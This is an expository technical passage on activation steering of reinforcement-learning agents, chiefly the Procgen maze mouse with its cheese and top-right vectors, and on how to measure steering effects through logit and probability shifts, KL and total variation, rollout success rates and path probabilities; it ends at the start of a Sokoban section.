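# Measuring the success and side effects of activation steering in reinforcement-learning agents

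## How a trained agent is steered through its activations

Activation steering changes what a trained neural network does by editing the numbers it computes while it runs. The weights, the parameters set during training, stay the same, so an experimenter can change the edit's strength or remove it at any time. The technique is best known from language models, but it also sometimes works on reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learned to act in a game or other environment by trying things and collecting reward.

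Agents that move through an environment are convenient for studying activation steering because anyone can watch where they go. Watching isn't enough to judge an edit, though, because an edit that damages the agent can also change where it goes.

### From observation to action

An agent chooses its actions with a policy, a network that takes in an observation (such as the current image of the game) and returns a probability for each action. Computing these probabilities from one observation is called a forward pass. The network is a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results and, in most designs, sets negative sums to zero. The numbers the layers compute are called activations. They change with each observation, even though the weights stay fixed after training.

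The last layer produces a score for each action, called an action logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

For example, suppose a toy network receives two numbers. The first is 1 if there is cheese to the left, the second is 1 if the path to the right is open, and each is 0 otherwise. The middle layer doubles the first number and copies the second, so with cheese on the left and an open path on the right, the activations are (2, 1). The logits for "left" and "right" equal the first and second activations, and the logit for "stay" is always 0. The softmax then gives "left" a probability of 0.67.

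Now take the cheese away. The activations become (0, 1), and the difference between the two cases is (2, 0). That difference can serve as a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers to add to a layer's activations after multiplying them by a chosen strength. Here is what happens when the cheese is present and someone adds the vector at a negative strength:

| Strength | Activations | Logits (left, right, stay) | Probabilities (left, right, stay) |
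|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | (2, 1) | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| −0.5 | (1, 1) | 1, 1, 0 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |
| −1 | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 |

At full steering strength, the toy agent mostly moves right, but the edit also unintentionally more than doubles its chance of standing still.

Networks that process images usually contain convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Such a layer outputs a stack of grids called channels, and each cell in a grid corresponds roughly to a place in the image. Each activation is therefore identified by its channel, row and column, and an experimenter can edit the activations at a chosen location.

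### The maze agent

Most of the early evidence comes from an agent that plays a mouse in a maze. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted a maze game from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. The original game places cheese anywhere in the maze. They trained an agent with the cheese always in the top-right corner. When they tested it with the cheese anywhere in the maze, it still walked to the corner. They also trained agents on mazes where the cheese could appear anywhere within a larger top-right region.

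Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, picked out the agent whose training region was 5×5 squares. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and no memory of earlier steps. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on 100,000 generated levels over 200 million time steps. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. At every step the network receives a 64×64 colour image of the entire maze, which can be as large as 25×25 squares, and it has five actions: up, down, left, right and do nothing. (The output layer has 15 scores instead of five, a leftover from an architecture built to play other Procgen games too. Several scores stand for the same action, and the action's probability is the sum of theirs.)

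When the cheese is in an unfamiliar place, this agent behaves inconsistently. In some mazes it goes to the cheese, in others it goes to the top-right corner, and in a few it settles somewhere else. It is more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese is near the corner or near the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. This mix is useful for steering research because the agent can already reach both destinations, so an edit only has to change how likely it is to go to each.

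Procgen mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. The paths from the start to the cheese and to the top-right corner run together for a while, then split at the decision square. A single forward pass with the agent on that square gives the probabilities of stepping towards the cheese and towards the corner. Mazes where the cheese lies on the way to the corner have no decision square, and Mini and colleagues excluded them when they analysed which goal the agent pursues.

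### Setting a single activation

Mini and colleagues made all their edits at one layer, about halfway through the network. That layer has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. They inspected the channels by eye and found eleven that track the cheese. In these channels, moving the cheese in the maze also moves a patch of positive values.

The simplest edit uses one of these, channel 55, which normally has a value of around 0.6 at the cheese. The experimenters overwrote one cell of the channel's 16×16 grid with +5.5, about nine times that value, and let the rest of the forward pass run as usual. The mouse then often heads for the part of the maze that corresponds to the edited cell, as though there were cheese there. The targeting is a little imprecise because each cell spans about one and a half squares of the 25×25 maze. "Strength" here means the value written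 into the cell. Mini and colleagues chose 5.5 after trying a range of values on a single maze. In a variant, they set one cell in each of the eleven channels to +1.0.

### Adding the difference of two forward passes

Another kind of edit touches the whole layer at once, and needs no knowledge of which channel does what. The best-known example is the cheese vector. To compute it, place the mouse on its starting square and draw the maze twice, once with the cheese and once without. Run a forward pass on each image and record the activations at the chosen layer. Then subtract the no-cheese activations from the cheese activations. If *h* stands for the layer's activations at some later step, *v* for the vector and α for the strength, the edited activations are

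h′ = h + αv

and Mini and colleagues used α = −1, which is to say they subtracted the vector, at every step of the episode. The intended effect is a mouse that takes no interest in cheese.

On the mouse's starting square, subtracting the vector recreates the network's activations for a maze without cheese, as it did in the toy network. On every other square, the activations differ from those used to compute the vector, so the arithmetic doesn't guarantee a sensible result. Experiments show that the subtraction often has a sensible effect there anyway. The vector carries over to another maze only if the cheese there is within about two squares of its position in the original maze.

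The top-right vector came from Alex Turner, who supervised the project and described the method in a 2023 post. His colleague Peli Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more strongly drawn to the top-right corner when the open squares of the maze extend closer to it. So Turner made a second version of an ordinary maze, with a path opened up to the extreme top-right square. He kept the cheese in the same place and the mouse at the start in both. The vector is the activations for the modified maze minus the activations for the original, at the same layer as before, and the experimenter adds it (α = +1) to draw the mouse into the corner. A formula in the main text of Mini and colleagues reverses the subtraction, but their appendix and Turner's instructions both use modified minus original.

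### Adding one constant to a whole layer

The crudest edit adds the same number to every activation in a layer. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes using this edit on an agent trained with PPO to play Heist, another Procgen game. In Heist the agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, and opens the matching locks to reach a gem. The agent has a reduced network with five convolutional layers.

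The idea came from a difference between the two agents. The maze network has channels that respond to cheese. In the Heist network, the same channels respond to every key and to the gem, but at different activation levels. Activations also start an episode strongly negative and rise as the agent collects objects. Adding a constant to the whole layer might therefore imitate a later stage of the game, when the agent needs a different key. This explanation is tentative, and it fits upward shifts better than downward ones, although both change the agent's target. It also can't be used to predict which constant will send the agent to which object, so finding a useful value requires trying many.

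The remaining kind of edit, ablation, replaces a component's activations so that they no longer carry information about the current input. Researchers use it mostly to find out what the component does.

### Other agents, other vectors

Since 2023, researchers have tried edits of these kinds on agents in Minecraft-like games, gridworlds, chess, simulated football and robotics. Most of these edits add a vector, but the source of the vector varies. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) uses a method close to the maze one on VPT, a Minecraft agent that learned largely by imitating human players. It adds three times the difference between VPT's activations in front of a tree and in an empty field. For robot policies, which learn mainly from demonstrations, *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) includes a baseline that adds the difference between average activations in successful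 and failed rollouts (complete episodes). *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the shift in activations that a round of reinforcement learning produced and adds it to the robot policy from before that round.

Steering can fail when the contrast used to build the vector is poorly chosen. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) built a small gridworld with two routes to one goal and tried to make a trained policy prefer the upper route. The obvious vector is the average activation over upper-route runs minus the average over lower-route runs. It failed because the network receives the same observation at the fork in both kinds of run, so its activations there are identical. Any difference in the averages comes from squares the agent visits after it has turned, and so describes the result of the choice instead of its cause. The cheese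 vector avoids this problem because its two images differ from the start. Poupart and colleagues instead compute how a small change in the activations would alter the probability of each action taken, weight that by how well the run scored on the new preference, and average the results into a vector.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a failed attempt to steer an agent towards other goals. The agent was trained with PPO to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The steering vectors came from linear probes, which are simple classifiers, trained to predict the agent's presumed goal from its activations. These probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation.

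### Redirected or broken

Suppose an experimenter subtracts the cheese vector and the mouse stops reaching the cheese. The mouse may now be walking to the top-right corner or shuffling back and forth in a dead end. The count of cheese eaten is zero in both cases.

Langosco and colleagues drew this distinction before anyone steered the maze agent, for failures that arise when a test differs from training. In a capability failure the agent no longer does anything sensible, while in goal misgeneralization it competently pursues the wrong goal. They formalized the distinction by asking whether an agent's path is more probable under a mixture of policies that each seek some goal or under a mixture of arbitrary rules for reacting to whatever is in front of the agent. The method worked in a small gridworld, where the probability of goal-seeking was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the wrong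 square and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random. But the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and it needs a sensible prior over goals, which is hard to find. Anyone evaluating a steering edit therefore has to use simpler measurements to infer whether the agent is still pursuing a goal.

An experimenter can also make the opposite mistake and credit the edit with a success it didn't cause. If the target square lies on the way to the corner, the base policy (the same network with no edit) would probably have taken the mouse through it anyway.

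An evaluator must therefore first choose what to measure. The shift in action logits or probabilities at one state is quick to compute, while running whole episodes shows whether the mouse reaches the target. Both results depend on which mazes and squares are tested and on how strong the edit is. To measure side effects, the evaluator checks whether the agent can still do the things the edit was supposed to leave alone, and whether a value such as +5.5 has pushed the network into a condition it never enters by itself. Ablation also requires choosing what to put in place of the missing activations, such as zeros, averages or values from another input.

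## Measuring the shift in action logits and probabilities

The quickest way to check an edit is to run two forward passes on the same observation, one with the edit and one without, and compare the action probabilities. The agent doesn't have to take any steps. There are several ways to summarize the comparison as one number, and the same edit can look large by one measure and negligible by another.

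### The measures

Let z(a) and π(a) be the logit and probability of action *a* under the base policy, and let z′(a) and π′(a) be the same quantities under the edit.

The logit difference between two actions is z(a) − z(b). The softmax divides both exponentials by the same sum, so the difference is also the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

z(a) − z(b) = ln( π(a) / π(b) )

Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the action probabilities, because the softmax multiplies every exponential by the same factor and then divides it out. Reporting that an edit raised the logit of "left" by 3 is therefore meaningless without the other logits. For the maze network, a ratio of action probabilities has to use each action's total probability, summed over all the outputs for that action.

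A close relative is the log-odds, which compares an action with all its alternatives together:

log-odds(a) = ln( π(a) / (1 − π(a)) )

Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of one half, and each further unit multiplies the odds by *e*, or about 2.7.

The plainest measures are the probability of the target action, before and after, and whether the most likely action changes. Two others take in every action at once. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes:

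TV = ½ Σ |π′(a) − π(a)|

This is the share of probability that the edit has moved from some actions to others, and it lies between 0 and 1. The action KL (short for Kullback-Leibler divergence) is

KL = Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / π′(a) )

and its unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. It is 0 when the two policies agree. It has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as the edit makes one of the base policy's usual actions closer to impossible. Exchanging π and π′ gives a different number, so it matters which comes first.

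Here are the values for the toy agent of the previous section, with cheese on its left, when someone subtracts the cheese vector at full strength:

| Measure | No edit | Edit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, left minus right | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Log-odds of left | 0.69 | −1.31 | −2 |
| Probability of left | 0.665 | 0.212 | −0.453 |
| Most likely action | left | right | reversed |
| Total variation distance | | | 0.453 |
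| Action KL, base policy first | | | 0.47 |
| Action KL, edited policy first | | | 0.43 |

"Left" is the only action that loses probability, so the drop in its probability equals the total variation distance. The logit difference between left and right does not measure the agent's greater tendency to stand still.

Total variation distance and KL are never negative, so they measure how far the policy moved but not whether it moved in the intended direction. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), a study of language models, treats this as an advantage of KL over the logit difference. Its aim is to find a small part of a network that reproduces the full network's output, so a deviation in either direction is an error. Steering, however, aims to change the policy in a particular direction. Poupart and colleagues found in simulated football that a random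 vector and a fitted vector with nearly the same action KL had very different effects on how often a team passed the ball.

### The case for logit differences

Most of the advice on choosing between these measures comes from work on language models, where researchers overwrite activations and measure how the next-word prediction changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most where they conflict. Their main reason is that the parts of a language model add their outputs to a running total. A part can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference regardless of the other parts, but the effect of that amount on a probability depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. The argument applies only loosely to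 the maze agent, because an edit made halfway through the network passes through several more convolutional layers before it reaches the logits.

Probabilities also saturate, meaning they barely move once they are close to 0 or 1. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of the language model Llama-2, gives the example of a prediction that goes from 99% to 99.9999%. The probability rises by less than one percentage point and its logarithm by only 0.01, but the logit rises by 9.22. An evaluator who looked only at the probability would conclude that the edit did almost nothing.

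When the starting probability is low, a large change in log-odds can also be a small change in probability, as work on the chess program Leela Chess Zero shows. Its policy network learned from games the program played against itself. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) took puzzles that the network solves and replaced its activations at one important square of the board. The log-odds of the best move fell by 1.88 on average, which is equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles that the same network gets wrong. In one puzzle, setting a single internal number to zero cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%, a fall of 1.79 in log-odds. The two effects are about equally large in log-odds, but the first corresponds to a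 drop of 37 percentage points and the second to a drop of less than 5. In the second case, the network's top move is still wrong, so the number of correct answers does not change.

The choice between probability and logit difference can change an experiment's conclusion. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) looked for where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts about a subject, such as a person or a building. The last token of the subject's name seemed considerably more important when they scored their edits by probability than when they scored the same edits by logit difference.

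The logit difference can make damage to the network look like successful steering. If the base policy strongly prefers the cheese, and an edit damages the network so badly that all the actions become about equally likely, the logit difference between the corner and the cheese rises from well below zero to about zero. This looks like progress towards the corner. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive and suggest also checking the logits or log-probabilities of the individual answers. Making the actions equally likely can't raise the difference above zero, so it can't explain a case in which the corner becomes clearly more likely than the cheese.

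### The cheese vector at the decision square

Mini and colleagues tested the cheese vector on 100 mazes. With the mouse on the decision square, they recorded the probability that it would step towards the cheese, step towards the top-right corner, or do anything else. Subtracting the vector cut the median probability of stepping towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03.

Most of the lost probability went to the corner step. The other actions, such as standing still or turning back, stayed about as likely as before. This is good evidence that steering didn't damage the network, at least on that square, since a network with flattened outputs would have spread the probability over all five actions. The effect was also consistent across mazes, with the cheese step becoming noticeably more likely in only one of the 100, by 0.005.

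In log-odds, 0.81 is about 1.45 and 0.03 is about −3.48, so the shift is about −4.9. The same shift would have very different consequences from other starting points:

| Probability before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability after | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 0.88 | −0.12 |
| 0.81 | 1.5 | −3.5 | 0.03 | −0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −4.9 | 0.007 | −0.49 |
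| 0.03 | −3.5 | −8.4 | 0.0002 | −0.03 |

A mouse that starts undecided almost never steps towards the cheese after the edit, while one that starts with a probability of 0.999 still does so nearly nine times in ten. The table is only an illustration, because the shift of −4.9 comes from two medians. The median maze before the edit may not be the median maze afterwards, so perhaps no single maze shifted by this amount.

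Poupart and colleagues measured the same effect in their two-route gridworld. They steered the policy towards the upper route and published the action probabilities for every square, averaged over five separately fitted vectors. At the fork, the probability of going up rose from 0.42 to 0.73, and that of going down fell from 0.54 to 0.19. At the far end of the upper route, where the agent has to go down to reach the goal, the probability of going up also rose, from 0.05 to 0.19, and that of going down fell from 0.93 to 0.75.

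By these figures, the logit difference between up and down rises by about 1.6 on both squares. At the fork, this reverses the agent's preference, as intended. At the end of the route, down remains by far the most likely action, but the agent now wastes a step by going up about one time in five instead of one in twenty. The vector seems to work partly by discouraging the agent from going down, wherever it is. An evaluator who measured only the fork would miss this side effect.

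Log-odds also help in interpreting a null result. When Mini and colleagues added the cheese vector instead of subtracting it, the probability of the cheese step didn't change. Saturation is a poor explanation because, although the probability was already high in many mazes, it started at 0.81 or below in half of them, and a log-odds shift of +4.9 would have raised 0.81 to 0.998. A better explanation is that the vector carries the information that there is cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it keeps that information from the rest of the network, while adding it only repeats information that is already there. Similarly, adding the top-right vector made the corner step more likely, but subtracting it didn't make that step less likely.

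### Averaging over squares and mazes

These measures can be taken at any open square, not just the decision square. Mini and colleagues also ran forward passes with the mouse on each open square of a maze and drew an arrow there, with π(right) − π(left) as its horizontal part and π(up) − π(down) as its vertical part. The difference between the maps with and without an edit shows where the edit acts. Short arrows are ambiguous, because a mouse that is equally likely to go left or right gets the same zero-length arrow as one that always stands still.

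Replacing the map with a single average is riskier because the average can hide a large change at one square. In a maze with 100 open squares, an edit might move 0.75 of the probability at the decision square from the cheese to the corner and change nothing elsewhere. The mean total variation distance would be only 0.0075, even though the mouse would now usually head for the corner. An edit that shifted 0.0075 of the probability on every square would produce the same mean, but its effect on the mouse's behavior would be hard to notice.

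Mini and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over squares can hide a large change at the decision square. When they swapped in activations from other mazes, the action probabilities changed by about 1% on average, but the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of mazes. A mean over squares is therefore of little use without the largest change, or the change at the squares where the agent has to choose.

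Averages over different inputs can also hide cases in which the edit backfires. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested steering vectors on 36 sets of questions. The vectors raised the mean logit difference in favour of the desired answer but lowered it for about a third of the individual questions. The cheese vector backfired much less often, with one small reversal in 100 mazes. Readers can only know this from the results for individual mazes, because the median alone would not rule out many reversals.

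### Correct moves in chess puzzles

Chess puzzles suit single-state measures well because each position has one clearly best move. In their paper of July 2026, Poupart and colleagues steered Maia-1500, a network trained to predict the moves of human players with a rating of 1500. (It therefore learned by imitation and not by reinforcement learning.) They chose three tactical themes: forks, pins and skewers. For each one they fitted a steering vector on 40 puzzles, then tested it on puzzles they had kept aside. Their measure is the average rise in the log-probability of the correct move *a\**:

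gain = mean of [ ln π′(a\*) − ln π(a\*) ]

The average gain over the three themes was 0.40 nats, and it varied by only about 0.005 between five repetitions of the fitting. This gain means the edit multiplied the geometric mean of the correct move's probability by about 1.5 (*e*^0.40). Fine-tuning the network's weights, with a similar limit on the overall change in policy, gave a gain of 0.38 nats. Steering did about equally well on versions of Maia trained on players rated 1100 and 1900, with gains of 0.43 and 0.42.

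With all three vectors active at once, the gain rose to 0.80 nats, a factor of about 2.2, so the themes reinforced each other. But when the experimenters applied the vectors only to the last part of the network, which turns its internal features into move probabilities, each vector alone still gave a small gain of 0.09 nats, while all three together made the correct moves slightly less likely, with a gain of −0.08.

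We can't tell from a gain of 0.40 nats how many more puzzles the network solves. Raising the correct move's probability from 0.01 to 0.015 is a gain of about 0.4 nats, and so is raising it from 0.4 to 0.6, but only the second is likely to make that move the network's first choice. A few extreme cases could also dominate the mean. If the correct move's probability rose from 0.001 to 0.1 in nine puzzles out of 100 and didn't change in the rest, the average gain would be 0.41 nats, and the network might not solve any more puzzles. Poupart and colleagues caution that the likelihood of puzzle moves measures a preference for tactics, not playing strength. Most positions in an ordinary game contain no fork, and a network with a stronger preference for forks may play worse in them.

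Sandmann and colleagues used a stricter test in their own steering experiment on Leela. They counted a puzzle as solved only if the network's most likely move was right on every player turn, or led to checkmate. A vector that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats raised the share of solved puzzles in a set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%. At the best strength, the edited network solved 519 puzzles that the base network had failed, and failed 129 that the base network had solved. Reporting both numbers is good practice, because the net improvement of 390 alone would hide the 129 new failures. The test still covers only puzzles, where the winning move is often a sacrifice and caution is often a mistake.

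How an agent picks its actions determines whether changes in its top move are the right thing to count. In a tournament run by Sandmann and colleagues, Leela's policy network earned a rating of 2268 when it always played its most likely move, but only 1367 when it sampled moves according to their probabilities. If an agent always plays its most likely move, a shift that leaves that move on top has no effect on its play. The maze agent samples its actions, so even the fall from 0.999 to 0.88 in the table above would matter, because its chance of stepping away from the cheese would rise from one in a thousand to about one in eight.

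### When one state is enough

A single-state measure can answer a question about a single decision, such as which way the mouse is more likely to turn at the fork or whether a network ranks the winning move highest. An evaluator can also use it to screen hundreds of vectors or strengths with a few forward passes each, then play full episodes only with the promising ones.

If steering changes the action probabilities only slightly in every state, this can also rule out a large change in behaviour. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), a paper on how to train a policy in safe steps, uses the following result. If the total variation distance between two policies in a state is at most α, their random choices can be paired so that they pick the same action with probability at least 1 − α. Suppose α is 0.001 on every square of a maze. Over 50 steps, the paired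 agents then make all the same moves with probability at least 0.999^50, or about 0.95, so the edit can alter at most about one episode in twenty. If α is 0.01, the guarantee falls to about 0.6, and if α is 0.1 it is practically useless. An evaluator who has only the action KL can still use this argument, because the square of the total variation distance is never larger than the KL.

Schulman and colleagues also prove a bound on the reward that a changed policy collects over whole episodes:

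η(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 4εγα² / (1 − γ)²

Here η is the expected total reward, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. L is a prediction of that reward that assumes the new policy visits the same states as often as the old one. The number ε is the most that any one action can gain or lose compared with the old policy's average in that state, and α is now the largest total variation distance in any state. The last term accounts for the possible error from the assumption about which states the agent visits, and it can be large. With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.01, it comes to about 4ε, so the bound allows a considerable loss even when the policy changes by only 1%. The bound was too strict for practical training, so Schulman and colleagues limited the average KL over visited states instead of the largest. This makes the calculation feasible but brings back the problem of dilution.

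Neither guarantee helps much when an edit works, because the edit then changes the policy a lot in at least some states. Subtracting the cheese vector shifts most of the action probability at a typical decision square. The mouse then walks into parts of the maze that it would otherwise seldom visit, with the edit still active. The forward pass at the decision square contains no information about what the mouse will do there. It may carry on to the corner or turn round after three steps and go back for the cheese.

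Robots that learned from demonstrations provide evidence that this gap is a practical problem. Their developers often use a local measure, the error between a policy's predicted actions and the demonstrator's, on recordings left out of training. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) reviews several comparisons of such measures with actual performance. In one, the saved version of a policy with the lowest error could perform 50 to 100% worse on the robot than the best version. In another, a policy's error rose during training while its success rate in simulation improved. The error correlates better with success when researchers measure it only in the critical parts of a task, which is a reason to measure the shift at decision squares rather than average it over a whole maze.

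## Measuring success over whole episodes

An evaluator has to run a steered agent through whole episodes to find out what it does after its first choice. The main measure is the behavioural success rate, the share of rollouts in which the agent does what the evaluator wanted. The edit stays active throughout each rollout. The rate depends on how rollouts are scored, so the evaluator should choose the scoring rules before seeing any results.

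### Scoring a rollout

Suppose the evaluator subtracts the cheese vector and wants the mouse to go to the top-right corner instead. Counting uneaten cheese isn't enough, because a mouse that can no longer navigate leaves it too. Counting the episodes in which the mouse reaches the corner is ambiguous, because eating the cheese ends the episode and reaching the corner doesn't. A mouse can step into the corner, walk away and eat the cheese 30 steps later. The evaluator could score the episode by which of the two squares the mouse reaches first, or by where it is at the end. Both rules are reasonable, but an evaluator who chooses between them after watching the rollouts can pick the one that makes the edit look better.

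The time limit also needs care, because a mouse that moves at random will eventually reach any square that the cheese doesn't cut off. Given enough time, even a badly damaged agent may therefore reach the target. But a very short limit counts a mouse as failing if it takes one wrong turn and corrects it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) allowed its agent 120 steps on ordinary levels of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, and 1,000 on much larger ones. For mazes of different sizes, the limit could be a fixed multiple of the shortest path.

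Each rollout ends with the agent reaching the new target, reaching its old goal, or doing neither. For example, an unedited mouse might eat the cheese in 71 of 100 mazes, and two different edits might both cut this to 6. With the first edit, the mouse reaches the corner in 90 mazes and does neither in 4. With the second, it reaches the corner in 25 and does neither in 69, so the second edit has probably damaged the agent.

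The base policy also needs to be run, because it often reaches the target without steering. Mini and colleagues ran the unedited mouse once in each of 5,239 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and it ate the cheese in 71.4% of them. If the mouse ate the cheese in 73% of these mazes after an edit meant to attract it there, the edit would have achieved almost nothing.

Both policies should play the same mazes. Procgen generates each maze from a number called a seed, so the evaluator only needs to reuse the seeds. The evaluator can then compare the results maze by maze, which is more informative than comparing the two totals. If the mouse reaches the corner in 40 of 100 mazes without the edit and in 60 with it, the edit may have gained 20 mazes and lost none, or gained 50 and lost 30. If the edit had no effect, each maze where the results differ would be equally likely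 to be a gain or a loss. The probability of 20 gains and no losses would then be about one in a million, while the probability of 50 or more gains out of 80 changes would be about one in 60. Some results change by chance because the maze agent samples its actions. The evaluator can see how many by running the base policy twice on the same mazes with different random draws.

Finally, a success rate needs an interval. For a share *p* of successes in *n* rollouts, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

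( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

For 94 successes in 100 rollouts, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 88% to 97%. For 9 successes in 10, it is 60% to 98%, which is too wide to distinguish a reliable edit from a mediocre one. The formula assumes independent rollouts, so it doesn't account for repeated rollouts in the same maze. A hundred rollouts in ten mazes contain less information about new mazes than one rollout in each of a hundred mazes.

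### Normalised path probability

Testing many targets with rollouts takes a lot of computation. Mini and colleagues wanted to know how well several edits could send the mouse to each open square in 100 mazes. At a hundred rollouts per target, a single maze with a hundred open squares would take 10,000 episodes for each edit. They instead used a measure that requires no rollouts.

Call the squares on the shortest path from the start to the target s₀, s₁, …, sₙ and the actions along it a₀, …, aₙ₋₁. Put the mouse on each square in turn, run a forward pass with the edit active, and read off the probability of the action that leads to the next square. The agent has no memory, so the probability that it follows the whole path without a single deviation is the product:

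P(exact path) = π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₙ₋₁|sₙ₋₁)

This number shrinks as paths get longer, even if the mouse is equally reliable everywhere. With a probability of 0.9 at every step, it is 0.59 for a path of 5 steps and 0.015 for one of 40. A map of these values would mainly show how far each square is from the start. Mini and colleagues therefore took the *n*-th root, which turns the product into the geometric mean of the action probabilities:

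P(normalised) = P(exact path)^(1/n) = exp( (1/n) Σ ln π(aᵢ|sᵢ) )

In the example, this normalised path probability is 0.9 for both paths, so the evaluator can compare near and distant targets. If the target is the starting square, the score is the probability of doing nothing.

Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from the mazes before testing their edits to reduce variance. They then wrote a high value into the cell for each target square and averaged the scores over all open squares. On 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven cheese-tracking channels.

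Mini and colleagues also scored the unedited policy, both without cheese on the target square and with real cheese there. They report these two results only as heatmaps, without averages to compare with 0.647 and 0.695. Averages would have been useful, because squares on the way to the top-right corner score well even without an edit. The edits still had some effect, since the ratio of edited to unedited scores was above 1 at every distance from the route to the corner. Real cheese worked better than any of the edits, and they infer that the network has other ways of tracking cheese besides the eleven channels.

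### From path probability to arrival

It would be easy to read 0.695 as a success rate of 69.5%, but it is an average per step. If a path has 20 steps and a normalised probability of 0.695, the mouse follows it exactly with probability 0.695²⁰, or about 0.0007. At 0.647, the probability is about 0.0002. The difference between the two edits looks small per step, but over 20 steps it makes a perfect run about four times as likely. (These are illustrations, because the published averages mix short and long paths.)

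The mouse can pause or stray and still arrive, so its probability of arriving is neither 0.695, the per-step probability, nor 0.0007, the probability of an exact run with no pauses or detours. In a 20-step corridor, a mouse that moves forward with probability 0.695 and otherwise stands still needs about 29 steps on average, and it arrives within 40 steps more than 99% of the time. If it steps backwards instead of standing still, it needs about 50 steps on average but still arrives eventually.

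The score can also hide a failure. Suppose two mice each have a path of 20 steps. The first takes the right action with probability 0.787 on every square and otherwise stands still. The second takes the right action with probability 0.99 on 19 squares but only 0.01 at the one fork, where it otherwise walks down the wrong branch and stays there. Both have an exact-path probability of about 0.008 and a normalised path probability of 0.787, which is higher than the average for the eleven-channel edit. Given 100 steps, the first mouse is practically certain to arrive, while the second arrives about one time in a hundred. The score hides this difference because it averages the fork with 19 easy squares, and an average over a whole maze has a similar problem.

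For an agent without memory, it is possible to calculate the probability of arrival directly. Run one forward pass with the mouse on each open square. Let u₀(s) be 1 on the target and 0 everywhere else, then repeat

uₖ₊₁(s) = Σ π(a|s) uₖ(s′)

where s′ is the square that action *a* leads to from *s*. Keep the value at 1 on the target throughout, and at 0 on the cheese if there is any, because eating it ends the episode. After T rounds, the value on the starting square is the probability that the mouse reaches the target within T steps. This has no sampling error and takes about a hundred forward passes in a maze with a hundred open squares. It doesn't work for agents with memory, whose next action depends on how they got to a square as well as on where they are.

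### When one step and the whole route disagree

The effect of a per-step change on the whole episode depends largely on whether the agent can recover from its mistakes. If a single mistake is enough to fail the episode, small differences in the error rate have large effects. Raising the error rate from 1% to 5% of steps cuts the chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake from 61% to 8%.

When a mistake is harmless, the agent can choose again. At the fork in the two-route gridworld of Poupart and colleagues, the steered policy goes up with probability 0.73 and down with probability 0.19. If it returns to the fork whenever it does neither, its chance of eventually taking the upper route is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.19), or about 0.79. This is close to the upper-route probabilities they report, 0.80 and 0.82 for two ways of setting the steering strength, compared with 0.43 without steering. The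 mistaken upward moves at the far end of the route also have little effect. Together with any other detours, they lengthen the average path from 4.36 steps to 4.54.

The action KL can be a poor guide to how an edit affects a whole match. In simulated football, Poupart and colleagues adjusted every edit to a KL of about 0.1. The unsteered team completed an average of 6 passes per match, compared with 5.6 with a random vector, 4.8 after fine-tuning and 29.8 with their fitted vector. Passing varied widely between matches, with a standard deviation of 16 passes for the fitted vector. The average goal difference fell from 0.2 to −0.4 with the fitted vector, but its standard deviation was more than one goal, so the data are too noisy to show whether the extra passing hurt the team.

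Whole-episode tests can still mislead an evaluator who records only the behaviour that the edit promotes. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), constant steering towards high speed kept a robot fast in cluttered scenes but made it fail its tasks considerably more often. An evaluator who measured only speed would have counted those failed episodes as successes.

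### Steering a Sokoban agent onto the longer route

In Sokoban, an agent on a small grid pushes four boxes onto four target squares. It can't pull boxes, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. This makes the game a harder test of steering than a maze, where the mouse can always turn back.

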